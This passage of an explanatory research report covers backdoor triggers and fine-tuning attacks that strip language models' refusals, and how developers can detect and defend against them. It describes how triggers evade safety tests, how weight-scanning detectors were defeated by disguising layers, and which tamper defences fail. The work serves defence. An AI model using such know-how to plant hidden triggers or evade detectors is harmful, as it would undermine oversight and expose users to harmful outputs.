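The second row is especially useful because its requests are still strange but no longer contain the repeated phrase. It isn't a perfect control, since a model might learn to treat any odd string as a cue. The meaningful phrase should be one that doesn't call for a different style of answer, such as a statement of the date.

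To test whether faster learning explains the trigger's effect, researchers would need to repeat the comparisons at several learning rates. If the trigger only gives the model an easier rule to learn, raw training at a higher learning rate should catch up with triggered training, as it does in the toy model. If the gain remains at every learning rate, including the best one for raw training, faster learning can't be the full explanation.

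They would also need repeated runs. Suppose scores from repeated runs on the same training set have a standard deviation of 0.07. With five runs per training set, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two averages is about 0.10. Five runs would therefore be enough to detect a gain as large as GPT-4's 0.19, but not one of 0.05.

On an open-weight model, the same runs could include the internal measurements that Cao and colleagues made. If the trigger works by making requests unlike those in refusal training, harmful requests might look less harmful in these measurements by the end of the request. If it works by changing how the answer opens, the measurements should change mainly at the last token before the answer. The trigger would have to come before the request, because these models process text from left to right and a later phrase can't affect the internal state at an earlier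 word.

The design requires five training sets, so training on each set five times at each of four learning rates would take 100 runs. Murphy and colleagues' runs on small open-weight models took about 15 minutes each, so all 100 would take about 25 hours. The main difficulty is the choice of model. The date trigger had no consistent effect on those small models, and outside researchers cannot examine the internal states of the commercial models that showed clear gains. The first step would therefore be to find an open-weight model, probably a larger one, in which random words reliably add harm when the target answers stay the same.

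## How can developers test for these effects and reduce them?

Developers who know what a model trained on should test it with harmful requests that resemble its training data, as well as with plain ones. When someone else trained the model, developers can look for a trigger in its weights or outputs, but these methods have worked mainly on small models and on triggers that are fixed phrases. A company that runs the fine-tuning itself has more ways to reduce the harm than one that publishes its model's weights.

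### Why can a harmful model pass a safety test?

Most safety tests use plain harmful requests. For a model fine-tuned with a trigger, they measure only its harmfulness without the trigger, H(1,0), which can be low even when its harmfulness with the trigger, H(1,1), is high. The GPT-4 models trained with the research-framing prompt and the Llama model trained on harmless news stories would both have looked fairly safe on these tests.

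Adding more plain requests to a test helps little. Even if 1% of requests contained a common style directive, a test of 300 would include only about three such requests, and a developer could easily dismiss three harmful answers as noise. A trigger of three random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ sequences, so a test is extremely unlikely to include the right one.

Developers could guess a trigger more easily if similar phrases also set off the behaviour, but the evidence conflicts. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trained trigger could also produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. In the 2025 experiments by Souly and colleagues, however, Llama usually still refused when the prompt contained a phrase that only resembled the trigger.

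### What should a better test include?

Developers who have the training data can search it for possible triggers, such as repeated phrases, shared system prompts and common formats or tones. They can then test each one by adding it to the same set of harmful requests. The search should cover meaning as well as wording, because training on lists weakened refusals even when the test requests asked for a list in new words.

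| What to give the model before and after fine-tuning | What a change after fine-tuning would suggest |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Refusals have weakened in general |
| Harmful requests with a phrase or style from the training data | Refusals have weakened in that context |
| Harmful requests with similar phrases or other styles | The trigger is broad enough for users to set off by accident |
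| Harmless requests on sensitive topics | The model has started to refuse too much |
| A general exam | The model has lost or gained capability |

The first two rows matter most for deciding whether to deploy a model. If H(1,1) is high, the model is unsafe whatever the cause. To find out whether the phrase made the training more harmful, developers also need H(0,0) and H(0,1). Measuring these requires a second training run with the phrase removed from the requests and the target answers unchanged.

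Finding no harmful answers in a small test is weak evidence of safety. If a model gives no harmful answers to 60 requests with a particular phrase, its true rate of harmful answers with that phrase could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. Each suspected trigger also needs its own set of requests, since averaging over 20 phrases could hide one that causes harmful answers every time.

Developers can also use MMLU-Pro to check whether a defence makes a model less capable. Hossain and colleagues attacked a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with TAR, a defence against tampering. Its highest harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's. But before any attack, it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version.

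### Can developers read a trigger from the weights?

A company that downloads a fine-tuned model may not have the training data to search for a trigger. Khilar instead looks for the trigger in the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights, without running the suspect model. The method requires the original model and six harmless fine-tuned versions of it. One serves as a reference, and the other five show how much fine-tuned models normally differ.

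Khilar first subtracts the reference model's weights from the suspect's, giving a difference ΔW for each weight matrix. For each token k in the vocabulary, the original model supplies a vector x(k), which represents that token as it enters a given layer. The token's score at that layer is

s(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the matrices that read the token.

A high score means that the suspect and the reference respond very differently to the token. But some tokens score highly in almost every fine-tuned model, and the scores from two unrelated harmless models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converts each score to

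z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / σ(k),

where μ(k) and σ(k) are the mean and standard deviation of that token's score across pairs of harmless models. Suppose one token scores 9 but averages 8.5 in harmless models, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z is only 1. A token that scores 3, with a usual average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, has a z of 10 and is much more suspicious. The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and returns the top-ranked token that looks like a word or a substantial part of one.

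Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. The procedure returned part of the correct trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. In a comparison on six backdoors, Khilar tried both z scores and raw scores in three cases. The z scores found the trigger in all three, while the raw scores found none.

The same scores can indicate whether a model has a backdoor at all. At first, this test gave false alarms on two of six harmless models, both trained at a lower learning rate than the comparison models. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the test still missed no backdoors. But zero false alarms in only six harmless models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 39%.

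An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. The method found none of 16 triggers when Khilar kept the backdoor out of the layers it scans and disguised those layers. It also failed on all eight models trained to suppress the signal it measures, although their backdoors worked as well as before. Finding a trigger doesn't show how to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

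These models have fewer than 500 million parameters, and their backdoor made them agree with wrong answers rather than comply with harmful requests. The trigger also appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, compared with 2% in the main jailbreak-tuning experiments. Style directives would probably be harder to find, because their wording can vary and Khilar's method works worst on common tokens.

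In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) looks for a backdoor's effect instead of its trigger. Bulut fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M to write code, and some secretly sent web requests to a different host when given a trigger. A script produces a one-page list of the tokens that fine-tuning affected most. A language model then reads the list with a short description of the fine-tuning's intended purpose, and judges whether anything outside that purpose looks dangerous.

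This reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 2.2% (95% interval about 1% to 4.5%). It flagged only 1 of the 47 when the description permitted the change of host, so it was not just reacting to an unusual word. But a simple rule-based script that read the same page did almost as well, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The reviewer was less successful when the backdoor changed. It found 11 of 16 backdoors that used a look-alike domain, 6 of 15 that added an extra request, and none of 12 that changed one character. It also missed all 48 backdoors that Bulut trained with LoRA. This gap is serious because LoRA is a common method that takes little compute, and Hossain and colleagues used it for their trigger and style attacks.

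A backdoor that removes refusals might also be harder to see on such a page than one that produces particular words, such as a changed web address, because compliant answers to different harmful requests may share little except a cooperative opening.

### Does running the model reveal more?

In Bulut's experiments, the second method was to run the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks and list the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. With this list, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 trained with LoRA, without knowing the trigger.

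The backdoor had therefore changed the models' probabilities even on ordinary tasks. Developers could look for a similar change in refusals by measuring how likely the model is to begin a compliant answer to a plain harmful request. If that probability rises from 0.01% to 1% after fine-tuning, developers who only read the model's answers will probably miss it. Bulut did not test refusals, and benign fine-tuning can also weaken them, so a rise would be a reason to investigate but would not prove that the model has a backdoor.

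Developers can also try to make the model reproduce its poisoned training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that samples text from the suspect model, looks for repeated phrases and tests them as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, so these results are better evidence about larger models than Khilar's or Bulut's.

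Sampling text from a model is less likely to reveal a trigger that depends on tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a harmless backdoor that activates when a user sounds obsessed with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Style instructions may pose the same problem, since users can request the same style in many different ways.

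Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions about scale in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors. Weight analysis worked best on small models with clean versions for comparison, and much less well on large ones. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that produces the bad behaviour, was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, but it takes far more computing power. The researchers consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models because there are too many possible inputs.

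Detection is much easier once the trigger is known. The TrojAI researchers trained linear probes on 40 language models, using inputs with and without known triggers. They scored how well each probe separated the two using ROC-AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best layer's score for each backdoor averaged 0.935. The average was 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere later. A backdoor that affects refusals may be closer to the harder case, because the harmful request can separate the trigger from the answer.

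In the harmless language-switching experiments in *LLM Forensics*, a probe also separated known triggers from other prompts almost perfectly. A provider could use such a probe to monitor a deployed model for a known trigger, but would first have to find the trigger.

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the training data, the original model and the final model together. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) presents an AI agent that does this. The agent detected 56.2% of malicious fine-tuning jobs with a false-alarm rate of 1%, including some that hid harmful examples in a cipher. It had more trouble with benign data that accidentally weakened refusals slightly.

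Even a 1% false-alarm rate could create a lot of work. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious. The agent would flag about 56 of them, along with 999 harmless jobs, so only about 5% of its alarms would be correct. That could be accurate enough to select jobs for closer inspection, but not to reject customers automatically.

### Can a secret trigger protect refusals?

A provider can use a backdoor to strengthen refusals. In *BackdoorAlign* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the provider adds a few safety examples to the customer's training data. Each example pairs a harmful request with a refusal and includes a secret prompt of 150 random tokens. After training, the provider adds the same prompt, hidden from the user, to every request.

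They tested this with only 11 safety examples against raw harmful fine-tuning on 100 examples. The table shows attack success as measured by a keyword check.

| Condition | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Harmful examples only | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| With 11 ordinary safety examples | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| With the same 11 examples and the secret prompt | 3.6% | 14.9% |

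Keyword checks can be misleading, but GPT-4's ratings of the answers showed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average harmfulness was 4.55 with ordinary safety examples and 1.73 with the secret prompt. Scores on general exams were almost the same as without the defence.

This is close to the reverse of a severity gain, since an irrelevant phrase made the same safety examples much more effective. But the training set also contained harmful examples without the phrase. As in the password experiment on dangerous advice, the phrase may have worked mainly by indicating which of two conflicting behaviours the model should show.

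The main experiment did not include an attacker who used a different trigger. With jailbreak-tuning, the model would learn to comply when a request contained the attacker's phrase and refuse when it contained the provider's. These results don't show whether it would comply or refuse if a later request contained both.

*Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more uses of helpful triggers on four open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The triggers made a model refuse harmful requests, adopt a style, identify itself or give otherwise restricted answers. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and use, the trigger produced the intended behaviour at least 94% of the time. The exception was restricted access on Gemma-2-9B, at 82%. Without the trigger, the behaviour appeared in no more than 4% of answers.

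The triggers were less reliable after further training. They mostly still worked after fine-tuning on Dolly's general instructions, but some weakened after fine-tuning on code, and the refusal trigger was especially sensitive in certain models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B could learn all four triggers at once with little interference. On Gemma-2-9B, however, the access trigger became much less reliable when the model also learned the other three.

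These tests used harmless data for the further training, so they give weaker evidence of protection against an attacker than BackdoorAlign does. Planted safety triggers could also complicate audits, because a scanner might flag them as backdoors. Li, Zhao and colleagues call for tools that can check a model's triggers against a declared list.

### Which defences survive further training?

Secret prompts help only when the provider controls every request. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave out the prompt, skip the safety examples and choose the training settings. Defences for open-weight models therefore have to be built into the model before release.

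Hossain and colleagues tested seven such defences on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The defences alter safety training, for example by simulating harmful updates so that the model learns to withstand them. None reliably resisted the full set of attacks while preserving the model's capabilities.

Four defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) changed the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks by at most 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. The remaining defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, which is no better than guessing. With these two defences, average harmfulness scores were still at least 0.70, though answers from such damaged models may have little practical use.

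Some defences did better against the weaker version of raw LoRA fine-tuning, which used 2% harmful data and at most 64 training steps. The researchers first searched for the defence settings that worked best against this attack, then searched again for the best attack on the defended model.

| Model and defence | Score without the defence | Score with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 |
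| Llama-3-8B with Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version of TAR | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Under the stronger attack, every defended model in this comparison scored at least 0.82, even with the improved settings. Despite its large effect on Qwen3-8B, Booster would therefore offer little protection against an attacker who had the weights. It might be more useful to a hosted service that limits training and screens out most harmful data. Before relying on it, a provider would need to repeat the test with triggers and style directives.

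A hosted service can also inspect the data, add refusals in the same style as the customer's examples (as SafeStyle does), limit the learning rate, test the final model and monitor how people use it. Stratified inoculation suits developers who train on their own imperfect data, since an attacker would have no reason to use it. Li and colleagues tested combinations of attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. Providers therefore have good reason to use several defences.

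### What fine-tuning do providers offer now?

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that many of these experiments used. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on July 2. The remaining customers can start new training until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models, including any harmful ones, will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

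OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists three models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide lists only o4-mini. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for shutdown on October 23, 2026. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 were due to shut down the same day, so outside researchers can no longer repeat the GPT-4 experiment with the year sentence.

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of some OpenAI models through its own cloud service. It announced that from April 2026 it would be the only provider of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini fine-tuning, for customers who had started by March 31. It promised to keep GPT-4o training open until at least the end of September and plans to retire the resulting models on March 31, 2027. In April, Microsoft (2026) also expanded reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to more than 13 regions.

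Microsoft describes two safety checks in its documentation. It screens the training data for categories such as violence and self-harm, and stops the job if the content is too severe. After training, it tests the model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

OpenAI appears to run similar checks on both the training data and the final model, though the evidence comes from customers' posts, which are weaker evidence than official documentation. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer quotes a message saying that OpenAI had blocked a training file because too many of its examples broke the company's usage policies. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer describes a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini that failed OpenAI's safety tests, although a model trained earlier on the same data had passed. A reply in the thread says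 that an update by OpenAI fixed the problem.

Limiting the size of a training set would not separate attackers from ordinary customers. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples for fine-tuning and recommends starting with 50, and Qi and colleagues needed only 10 harmful examples to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

### Should developers assume that refusals can be removed?

Murphy and colleagues argue that, until better safeguards exist, companies and policymakers should treat the release of any fine-tunable model as the release of an equally capable version that will help with harmful tasks. In practice, a developer would deliberately remove the model's refusals, check that it is still as capable, and measure how much it could help with serious crimes. The developer would then decide whether to release the model based on those results, not on how often the original model refuses.

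The case for testing is strongest for open-weight models. In all 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 while mostly preserving capability. Triggers add little to this case, because fine-tuning on harmful data alone already brought many models close to the maximum score.

For hosted services, the assumption may be too pessimistic. If data screening stops 80% of attacks, testing the final model stops half of the rest, and monitoring stops half of those that remain, only 5% of attempts would succeed. But an attacker making 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, so the provider would also need to identify and ban repeat offenders. A stealthy trigger would especially weaken the testing of the final model.

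The fine-tuned model may also be less capable than the original, so developers could overestimate the risk if they assume its capabilities are intact instead of measuring them directly.

Critics could also object that restricting one model achieves little if people can already download a similar one. Hossain and colleagues cite an estimate that the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones. If so, the restriction's benefit would be mostly temporary, and legitimate customers would lose a useful service. But a delay of several months could matter for a model with a new, dangerous ability, because it would give others time to prepare.

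Refusals would still be worth training under this policy, because most users never fine-tune a model, but they couldn't be the main reason for considering a dangerous model safe to release. One alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that removing its refusals reveals less. Hossain and colleagues did not study that approach, so the failure of the seven defences is little evidence of whether it would work.
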